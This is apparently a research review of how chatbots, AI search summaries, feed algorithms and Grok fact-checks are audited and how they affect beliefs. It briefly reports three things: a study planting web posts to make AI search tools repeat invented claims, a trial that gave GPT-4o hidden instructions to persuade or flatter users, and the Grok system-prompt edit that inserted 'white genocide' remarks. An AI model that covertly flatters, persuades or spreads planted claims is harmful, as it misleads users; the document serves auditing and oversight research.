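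Chatbots generate answers partly at random, so auditors also need to repeat questions. A chatbot that gets a question wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. But repeated answers to one question add less information than answers to new questions:

variance of the average = variance between questions ÷ number of questions + variance within questions ÷ (number of questions × repeats)

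A very large audit can be less precise than it looks if it asks the same questions many times. Suppose 14% of answers are wrong, and half of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. Asking 1,000 questions once gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 percentage points either side. Asking 100 questions ten times also produces 1,000 answers, but the interval is about 5 points either side. Fortune (2025) describes a study of the 2024 US election in which Sarah Cen and colleagues collected about 16 million answers by asking 12 models 573 basic questions, varied in 22 ways, almost daily for about four months.

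### What counts as a mistake

The share of chatbot answers that fail an audit can depend more on the scoring standard than on the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found problems in nearly a third of answers about voting, counting incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

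Scoring whole answers also gives higher error rates than scoring individual claims. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with ten claims will contain at least one error.

Xu and colleagues split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the summary cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages contradicted 4.1%, and for a further 7.0% the researchers found nothing on the point in the text they could retrieve. This measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. It can pass a false claim that repeats a cited page's mistake, or fail a true claim because the summary cites the wrong page.

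Ratings of the sources also depend on how credibility is measured. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the sites in the ordinary results on the same page. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) had found the opposite. It sorted sites into credibility categories, whereas Xu and colleagues used a continuous score that combines several sets of ratings. The two studies also used different queries and dates, so the scoring method may not explain the whole disagreement.

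Slant is harder to score because there is no official answer to check against. Auditors can instead ask the same question about each candidate and compare the answers, as Cen and colleagues did with adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "competent". A difference in the answers doesn't prove bias, since the candidates may really differ.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode on questions about 63 close races in the 2026 midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

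A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming each product supplied the same number of answers. Far more people use ChatGPT and Google than Claude or Copilot, so the error rate for the average voter was probably below 14%.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports the companies' responses. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results using the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

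A developer interface lets programmers send questions straight to the model. It is cheap and fast, and auditors can often keep using the same model version for months. But the public product adds the company's instructions, and it may add web search, location or notices that the auditor never sees. For example, Anthropic shows Claude users a banner that directs them to a nonpartisan voting guide. Anthropic also notes that Claude does not know about recent events unless it searches the web, so an audit with search turned off could record an outdated voter registration deadline that the public product would have corrected.

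Earlier audits commonly took the same shortcut of testing models without the public products built around them. In a test by the AI Democracy Projects (2024), for example, teams of experts voted on whether such models' answers were inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, and the nonprofit's reply is the right kind of answer. The strongest version would be a paired test that asks the same questions through both interfaces on the same day. About 180 questions on each interface would usually be enough to detect a fall in Claude's error rate from 33% to 20%. The objection applies only to Claude, so it would not explain Copilot's errors.

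### GPT-4o compared with Google News

An audit can also compare an AI system with the service it might replace. *The News with ChatGPT* compares 592,008 articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for political queries in 11 countries. The articles from GPT-4o were significantly less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News, but slightly less partisan.

With so many articles, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its significance. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, another version of the study, reports 80,640 queries, or about seven articles per query. Articles retrieved for the same query tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent articles would.

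The researchers used a chatbot they had built, which made the comparison easier to control, but its search results could differ from ChatGPT's. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether current chatbots still find worse news than Google. The study is now useful mainly as a design to repeat with newer systems.

### Attempts to shape the answers

AI search tools write their answers from web pages, so people can try to influence them by publishing pages. Companies now sell this as "generative engine optimisation". *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it works by publishing posts about an invented concept, an invented product and an existing debate about technology. The researchers put distinctive details in the posts, checked that the AI tools had not used these details before, and then questioned ten tools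 every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited the posts | Answers that cited them | Share of answers citing them after a tool's first citation | Share repeating the planted details after a first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36% | 5% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 16 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages overstate the effect because they leave out tools that never cited the posts. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers cited the posts, and 75 repeated the planted details. DeepSeek never cited the posts. The researchers then tried ten more invented topics, and nine appeared in at least one tool's answers.

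The concept probably did best because nothing else on the web competed with it. The product was also invented but did much worse, possibly because questions about which product to buy lead a tool to pages about established rivals. Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another made-up research topic, and one tool repeated its claims within an hour. This shows that such promotion can work, but one purchase is too few to estimate how often it does.

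One tool still cited the invented concept four days after the posts were deleted, so an audit that stops when a false page is deleted may miss some of its effect.

For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided political topics. A well-known politician gets plenty of competing coverage, like the existing debate, while a candidate for a local judgeship may be closer to the invented concept. Anthropic's usage data showed that people are also more likely to ask a chatbot for help with such low-profile contests.

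The evidence on campaigns' own pages is less direct because the midterm test measured which sites the products cited, not whether anyone had published the pages to influence the products. Campaign websites supplied 4.6% of all citations. When researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets' share rose too, but only to 8.3%.

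Misleading pages can also get into answers without any campaign behind them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses across the US. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

### Grok and the case for continuous auditing

A company can change its chatbot's answers much more directly by editing the chatbot's instructions. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which X users also tag to fact-check posts, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish the prompts and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

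Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. To catch it, auditors would have needed to compare answers to those questions from before and after the change, which is the main reason to ask a fixed set of questions every day.

Daily audits can still miss rare changes. If a new instruction affects 1% of answers, an audit that asks 200 questions a day has an 87% chance of getting at least one affected answer on a given day. If the instruction affects 0.1% of answers, the chance falls to 18%.

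Finding a change is also easier than explaining it. Fortune reports that in the 2024 election audit, the models associated Joe Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him as the candidate. The researchers did not claim that the switch caused this, because other things had changed too. To help find the cause, auditors can use the developer interface to keep asking an unchanged version of the model the same questions, with the same search results. If only the public product's answers shift, the company has probably changed the product.

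### From answers to beliefs

Liu and colleagues measured whether their invented claims appeared in answers, not whether anyone believed them. The voting test also examined only the answers. In the AP-NORC survey, 12% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 7 in every 1,000 adults would have received such an answer. Some of those people would have checked an official website or already known the right date, and an audit cannot count how many believed the chatbot and missed their chance to vote.

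## Measuring what AI summaries do to people who search

To learn whether an AI summary changes people's minds, researchers have to show it to some people and withhold it from others. They have done this on mock results pages that they fully control and in people's own Google searches, where they control very little. Other experiments fall in between, giving people a topic to research with a real chatbot or search engine.

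### Mock results pages

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) built a search page and showed it to 2,004 US adults on Prolific. (This is a different Xu from the one who audited Google's AI Overviews.) Each page was about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It listed 12 results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

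A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the same 12 results, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no facts to the page, so any effect had to come from how it selected and repeated facts, and from its prominence.

Afterwards, participants rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a policy to restrict it. The table shows differences from the control group in points on the six-point scales, and negative numbers mean shifts towards the harms side.

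| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25 SD) | −0.40 (0.27 SD) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09 SD) | −0.35 (0.21 SD) |
| View of the policy | +0.06 (0.04 SD) | −0.34 (0.23 SD) |

The shift in attitudes is about 7.5 points when converted to a 100-point scale. This is roughly the shift that a 200-word message from GPT-4o produced in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, though the topics and participants were different, so the comparison is only approximate.

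The paper's abstract reports that summaries moved all three outcomes, based on a joint test of whether either kind of summary had an effect. On their own, the summaries of benefits clearly moved only attitudes, and their effects on intentions and policy views could be due to chance. The difference in strength between warnings and endorsements could also be due to chance, so the results don't establish that warnings work better.

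A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, by 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though only the difference for harms is distinguishable from zero. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

People who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI shifted their views and intentions most. Both patterns were clearest for summaries of benefits. For summaries of harms, familiarity with the topic made no clear difference, and trust in AI was associated with larger shifts in intentions and policy views but not in attitudes. However, Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust only after people had seen the page. Someone who has just read a convincing summary about raw milk may feel better informed about it or think more highly of AI, so the persuasion itself could partly explain these patterns.

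The page also differed from a real one in ways that probably enlarged the effect. Readers couldn't click the results, so they couldn't check a summary they doubted. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, although the results below them were balanced. Real summaries may be narrow without being one-sided. *The Rise of AI Search* compared 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025 and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category of information, but similar answers can each mention both benefits and harms.

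### Research with a chatbot or a search engine

Researchers get closer to ordinary use when they assign a topic and let people look it up with a working tool. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,858 UK residents, split between two comparisons. Only the first compared chatbots with search, with 1,147 people using either an internet search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). In the second, 1,711 people all used GPT-4o, which was given hidden instructions to persuade or flatter some of them.

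Participants began by rating 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, which the researchers had picked at random, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a control, because people's answers can change a little simply from reading the same statements twice:

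effect of research = change in (agreement with true statements − agreement with false ones) on researched topics − the same change on other topics

Suppose people start out agreeing with true statements 1 point more than with false ones. If the gap grows to 1.4 points on the topics they researched and to 1.1 on the others, the effect of the research is 0.3 points.

Research had an effect of 0.26 averaged across the two tools, measured on the scale of the paper's statistical model rather than in points. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% credible interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The title's "as effectively" is stronger than these results support. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as practically zero, so the whole interval would have to fall within that range to show that the tools are equivalent. The interval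 is more than twice as wide as the range. Chatbots could have been about 30% less effective than search, or two-thirds more effective.

The result is still good evidence that chatbots of that generation didn't leave people worse informed than before they asked. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for people who used search.

Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that the instructions to persuade or flatter made a difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which chatbots moved opinions by ten points or more, because the trial was poorly suited to detecting such a shift. Its persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, which would have pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it. The main analysis pooled both groups, so even large shifts could have cancelled out.

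Researchers repeating the first comparison would also need a different control group. The paper describes its search condition as free of AI but notes that most search engines now add AI features such as summaries. Unless the researchers hid those features, they would be comparing two AI tools.

### The same text with and without an AI label

A chatbot's answer and a page of search results differ in wording, layout and reputation. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, isolated the effect of reputation. They collected Google's AI Overviews for nine queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and showed them to 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw the text presented as AI search, and others saw the same information presented as traditional search. All participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the information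 was.

Separately from the trust experiment, Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries in each of seven countries and recorded how often Google answered with AI. They call this "global exposure", but it is an audit of queries. Google gave AI answers to 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular site. The rate varied less by country, at 42% of queries in the US and 33% in Brazil.

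In the experiment, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it, but this is one of the study's weaker findings. Li and Aral repeated their tests by randomly reshuffling people's group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large. Only the AI label's effect on trust changed in statistical significance. Among the nine queries, the drop in trust was clear only for the one about inflation.

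The evidence on references is stronger and more worrying. Adding references to an AI answer made people trust it more and made them more willing to share it, and invalid or invented references had as much effect as real ones. Highlighting low-confidence passages reduced both trust and willingness to share. Trust fell even when the display also highlighted high-confidence passages.

Like ratings of persuasiveness, these ratings don't show whether an answer changed anyone's mind.

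### Hiding summaries in people's own searches

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested AI summaries on searches that people were making anyway. They built a Chrome extension that recorded people's Google searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it also deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. If there had been a gap, people would have noticed that something was missing, and the first ordinary result would have been further down the screen, where fewer people would click on it.

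Few people seemed to notice that the summary was hidden. In a survey at the end, more than 95% of the people in this group and in the control group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Pages took 2.02 seconds to load with the summary hidden and 1.97 seconds in the control group, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The extension ran only in Chrome on a computer, so Agarwal and Sen needed people who did most of their browsing there. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people on Prolific started the screening survey. The researchers turned away 1,574 for reasons such as using another browser or search engine, and another 447 did not finish the survey or install the extension. The extension then checked the previous 20 days of browsing history and rejected 581 people who had fewer than ten Google visits, fewer than 25 websites or fewer than ten active days. The researchers removed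 another 43, including 19 who were paid to rate search results for Google, which left 1,065.

These checks kept out people who use a computer mainly to fill in surveys, but they also skewed the sample towards heavy desktop users. The study has no data on phones, where a summary fills more of the screen.

The software assigned 396 people to ordinary Google, 374 to Google without summaries and 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 people in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. The shortfall matters little for clicks, because they had calculated that 125 people per group was enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

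### From clicks per search to lost traffic

When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.37 times per search, not counting advertisements. People for whom the extension had hidden it clicked 0.62 times:

fall in clicks = (0.62 − 0.37) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 40%

These figures come from the revision of June 2026, which puts the fall at 39.8% before rounding. The April draft had 0.38 and 0.61 clicks, a fall of about 38%, and used 70,132 searches where the revision uses 68,089. The share of these searches that ended without a click to another site was 73% with the summary and 54% without it. (In April the first figure was 72%.)

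The same gap sounds larger in reverse, as a 68% rise from 0.37 to 0.62. PPC Land's account of the paper mixes the two directions. It gives a 39.8% fall for all summaries but an 88% rise from removing those at the very top of the page, equivalent to a 47% fall.

For websites as a whole, the loss is smaller because only 41% of searches triggered a summary. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.25 gives about 0.10 fewer clicks per search, or roughly a sixth of the clicks people would otherwise have made. If Google showed summaries on more searches, the loss would grow. Agarwal and Sen note that *The Rise of AI Search* found summaries on 67% of its queries, but those queries came from a curated list.

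The loss could be smaller if summaries also encourage people to search more. Agarwal and Sen report no change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. In the April draft, people without summaries made about 5 fewer searches over the two weeks than the control group's average of 98, with a confidence interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more.

Summaries at the top of the page account for almost all of the effect on clicks. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search with a summary in that position and 0.60 without it. Summaries lower down had no measurable effect (0.68 against 0.69). But Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower on pages where people want a particular website anyway. The mock-page study avoided this problem by assigning the position at random.

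Google has argued that clicks from pages with a summary are higher quality. If summaries mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should last longer on average. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed on the websites or how often they left almost immediately. They also found that only about 8% of clicks came from links inside the summaries.

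### Searches that triggered no summary

On 59% of searches there was no summary to hide, so both groups saw the same kind of page. If the group without summaries had happened to include people who click more, or if the extension had changed behaviour in some other way, the difference should have appeared on these searches too.

| Clicks per search (April draft) | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
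|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The gap of 0.03 in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. Even if it reflected a real difference between the groups, subtracting it would still leave a drop of about 0.2 clicks per search, or more than a third.

This check works only if hiding summaries does not change what people search for. Someone who doesn't get a quick answer might keep rephrasing the question. The share of searches that triggered a summary was similar in the two groups (43% and 41%), so this probably didn't happen often.

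The table also helps to interpret Pew's observational finding that people clicked about half as often on pages with a summary. Chapekis and colleagues did not attribute that gap to the summaries. In the left-hand column, the only one an observational study could provide, clicks are 40% lower on searches with a summary. When the summaries were hidden, those searches got almost as many clicks as the rest (0.61 against 0.66), so the summaries caused most of the gap among these participants.

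### Dropouts in AI Mode

The AI Mode group's results are harder to interpret because many people refused the treatment. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that made Google show only a plain list of links, which Agarwal and Sen also counted as dropping out. The groups with and without summaries lost people at similar rates, while the AI Mode group lost many more.

Those who stayed clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for all searches in the control group. Dropouts alone could produce a gap like this. If AI Mode had no effect on clicks, and half its users made 0.8 clicks per search while the other half made 0.3, the average would be 0.55. If half of the more frequent clickers then left because they wanted their links back, the average among those who remained would fall to 0.47. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

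They counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained. This has the opposite effect, raising the number of clicks per search.

A second field experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, found an effect in the same direction. According to *Examining New Research*, a search marketer's summary of the paper (Lazuk, 2026), the team randomly varied the version of Google that 1,100 people used day to day. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April draft. An AI Mode-only version cut the share by 18.8 points, lowered trust in the information people found, and increased the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points.

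### Satisfaction

Agarwal and Sen's final survey asked people to rate Google search from 1 to 5. Overall satisfaction averaged 4.0 both with and without AI summaries, and ratings for the quality of information and ease of finding it were just as close. The researchers conclude that summaries take traffic from websites without measurably improving the search experience.

The ratings support a narrower conclusion because they could easily miss a small benefit, such as a summary that saves 20 seconds on some searches. People rated two weeks of searching as a whole, fewer than half of their searches had involved a summary, and hardly anyone had noticed that the summaries were gone. The scale can detect a large and obvious change, since satisfaction in the AI Mode group was more than a point lower, even among those who stayed. But in the e-book experiment, a chatbot steered people's choices without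 noticeably reducing their confidence in those choices. Satisfied searchers may likewise have received different information without knowing it.

### What a live experiment on beliefs would need

The mock-page study measured attitudes on an artificial page, while Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction on real ones. Even together, the two results cannot show how summaries affect beliefs in everyday searches, because the studies compared summaries with different alternatives. On the mock page, the alternative was a list of headlines that nobody could open. In real searches, people without a summary visit more websites. If those websites support the same conclusion as the summary, clicks could fall by 40% without any change in what people believe.

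No published live experiment seems to have measured people's beliefs about the subjects they search for yet. The closest result is Wang and colleagues' finding on trust in Google as a source of information.

The same kind of browser extension would work, but researchers would have to know in advance which beliefs to ask about. They could choose a subject that many participants will look up during the study, such as a ballot measure in the last weeks before an election. All participants would answer questions about it at the start and end of the study. Some of the questions would have correct answers, so that researchers could tell whether people had become better informed or only more favourable.

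The extension should also save the text of every summary, including the hidden ones. Google may show one voter a summary that favours the measure and another a summary that opposes it. If the analysis ignored which side each summary favoured, their opposite effects would cancel out, as probably happened in the trial of persuasive chatbots.

The sample would have to be far larger than for clicks. Suppose one participant in 20 looks up the measure and triggers a summary, and the summary moves those people by 0.25 SD, as in the mock-page study. The average effect across all participants would be only 0.0125 SD, and researchers would need about 200,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. But the extension records when Google produces a summary, even if it then hides the summary, so researchers could compare only the people in both groups whose searches triggered one, provided that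 hiding summaries doesn't affect who looks the measure up. That would take about 500 such people, and so about 10,000 participants.

Asking every participant to look up the measure, in their own browser and whenever they like, would reduce the total to roughly 500. But the researchers would no longer learn how many people would have looked it up unprompted.

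## Measuring the AI that social platforms run: feeds, fact-checks and writing tools

Researchers have run live experiments on how social media feeds affect people's opinions, but not yet on how AI search does. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 to use only one version of their X feed for about seven weeks, then surveyed their political views.

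Besides ranking posts, platforms now run chatbots that check claims and tools that help users write. A platform can test any of these on its own users at any time. Outside researchers need the company's cooperation or must rely on the settings, public data and programming tools it leaves open.

### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" tab, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore run an experiment without X's help, by assigning people to a tab at random and paying them to stay on it.

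The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one.

This split gave the researchers two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, some had to switch to the algorithmic feed and others had to stay. The difference between the two groups is the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who already used the algorithm gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows intent-to-treat effects in percentage points.

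| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching on are statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the effects of switching off are. But the estimated sizes are imprecise. For the Trump investigations, the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

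The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, with an interval of about −0.03 to +0.06, calculated from the published p-value. If switching the algorithm off had undone its effect, the index would have moved back by about 0.12 SD, which is far outside that interval. A small sample therefore can't explain why switching it off had no detectable effect.

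Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

The researchers measured opinions through surveys. On X itself, they observed whom people followed, for the 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Compliance was also mostly self-reported, with about 85% of participants saying they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran a browser extension that recorded the setting, 89% were on the assigned feed, though people who agree to install such an extension may be more likely to comply than other participants.

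### Why switching off can show no effect

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. The study only tested switching an algorithm off, so it doesn't show that feed algorithms have no influence on politics. Switching off the algorithm on X didn't change users' political attitudes either.

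Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological feeds, while news outlets wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feeds (17.1% against 14.6%). People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, and by the end, conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts in these people's chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched.

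That last comparison is based on few people, because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. The experiment also had no group that switched the algorithm on and later off again. The claim that the algorithm's effects persist is based on combining evidence from people who began following new accounts and people who kept their old ones. Randomly assigning participants a second time after the seven weeks would have tested that claim directly.

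The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the comparison. People who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the results, but it can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's own feed.

Other differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast with Meta. X's algorithm promoted conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans, whereas an algorithm that gave each side more of its own content could push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Some outcomes are also harder to change; polarisation stayed the same on X even when the algorithm was switched on. But ranking can affect polarisation. In another independent experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension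 moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's X feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party.

The two effects are also relevant to different policy questions. A regulator who wants to require chronological feeds for existing users needs to know the effect of switching the algorithm off, which on X was close to zero over seven weeks. Researchers need the effect of introducing the algorithm to learn how much it has already shaped opinion. The cleanest test would randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or chronological feed from their first day. X could do this easily, while outsiders would have to find people who were about to join.

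### Paying people to follow chosen accounts

A feed experiment changes much of what a person sees at once, so it can't isolate the effect of particular accounts. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, without altering their feeds directly, encouraged some to follow five recommended creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group got progressive creators who mostly discussed politics, and another got progressive creators who seldom did. A placebo group got creators who almost never mentioned politics, and a control group got no recommendations.

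Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly. The researchers therefore offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The quizzes covered only non-political content, so nobody earned money by memorising political arguments. Participants offered quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

Around the election, people quizzed on either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than the placebo group's. But the placebo group had become more conservative than the control group. The quizzes had increased participants' time on social media by about 10%, and Chmel and colleagues suspect that this exposed them to more of the right-leaning content that was prominent at the time.

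The measured effect therefore depends on the comparison group. Comparing the progressive groups with the placebo group isolates the effect of the creators' content, because all of these groups had a reason to spend more time on the apps. Comparing them with the control group also includes the effect of that extra time, which was probably in the opposite direction.

As in the X experiment, surveys measured the changes in opinion. The researchers also observed some behaviour outside the platforms. Following progressive creators shifted donations towards liberal causes by about 10 percentage points but had no detectable effect on turnout.

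The trial measured these effects in people who could earn up to $180 for paying attention, and it provides little evidence of how often a platform's algorithm would show them such videos. Chmel and colleagues argue that people who choose a creator will trust that creator more, which would make the trial's estimates too low. But people who expect a quiz probably watch more closely than ordinary users, which would make the estimates too high. The creators in the trial were human, but researchers could use the same design to study accounts that post AI-generated videos.

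### How well Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers

X users can tag Grok or Perplexity's chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected these requests for *@Grok Is This True?*. The latest version covers 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

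The share of chatbot use that counts as fact-checking depends on the definition. An earlier version of the paper put it at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to classify 169,137 requests to Grok in many languages from March to May 2025, and 17.8% were labelled as attempts to verify something.

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts and compared their ratings with Grok-3's. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). With 188 posts, either figure could be off by up to about 7 points, so Grok could still be several points worse than a professional. An earlier version of the paper, with 100 posts, found a larger gap, with 54.5% agreement for the Grok bot and 64.0% for the fact-checkers.

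A chatbot can agree with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other and still make more serious mistakes. Two fact-checkers might disagree about whether a post is false or merely misleading, while a chatbot calls the same post true. Each counts as one disagreement, but only the chatbot's verdict would reassure someone who believed the post. Researchers should therefore report opposite verdicts separately from smaller disagreements.

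Wack and Warren's data allow a rough version of this check. They had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. When Perplexity reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. At least one model was therefore wrong on roughly a sixth to a fifth of these posts. Both could also be wrong on posts where they agreed, because they may rely on the same web pages.

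An average over many posts can hide failures during breaking news, when people have the most questions and reliable sources are scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. An agreement rate also applies only to the version of Grok tested, because xAI can change Grok's instructions overnight, as the "white genocide" episode of May 2025 showed.

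A test that uses only false posts would miss much of what Grok does. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts to be true, among those on which it gave a clear verdict. Researchers also need both true and false posts to distinguish general suspicion from a better ability to tell true from false.

### Who sees the fact-checks and who believes them

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues measured belief change in a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. They report that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but not when they knew that Perplexity had.

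An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found less benefit. The model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. They lowered belief in true headlines that the model wrongly labeled false and raised belief in false headlines that it labeled uncertain. Newer models may do better because they make fewer such errors. The experiment also shows that a model's accuracy on false headlines alone can't predict how its fact-checks will affect readers.

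Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's fact-checking replies on X rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. Even if a reply corrects most of its readers, it corrects only a small share of the people who see the post. Nobody has observed this belief change on X, so for now researchers have to estimate it by combining the effect measured in surveys with data on views.

The people who ask Grok for fact-checks also differ from survey participants, who read a fact-check because the survey shows them one. Someone who tags Grok has already begun to doubt the post or wants to embarrass its author. Using automated coding, Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or containing no real question.

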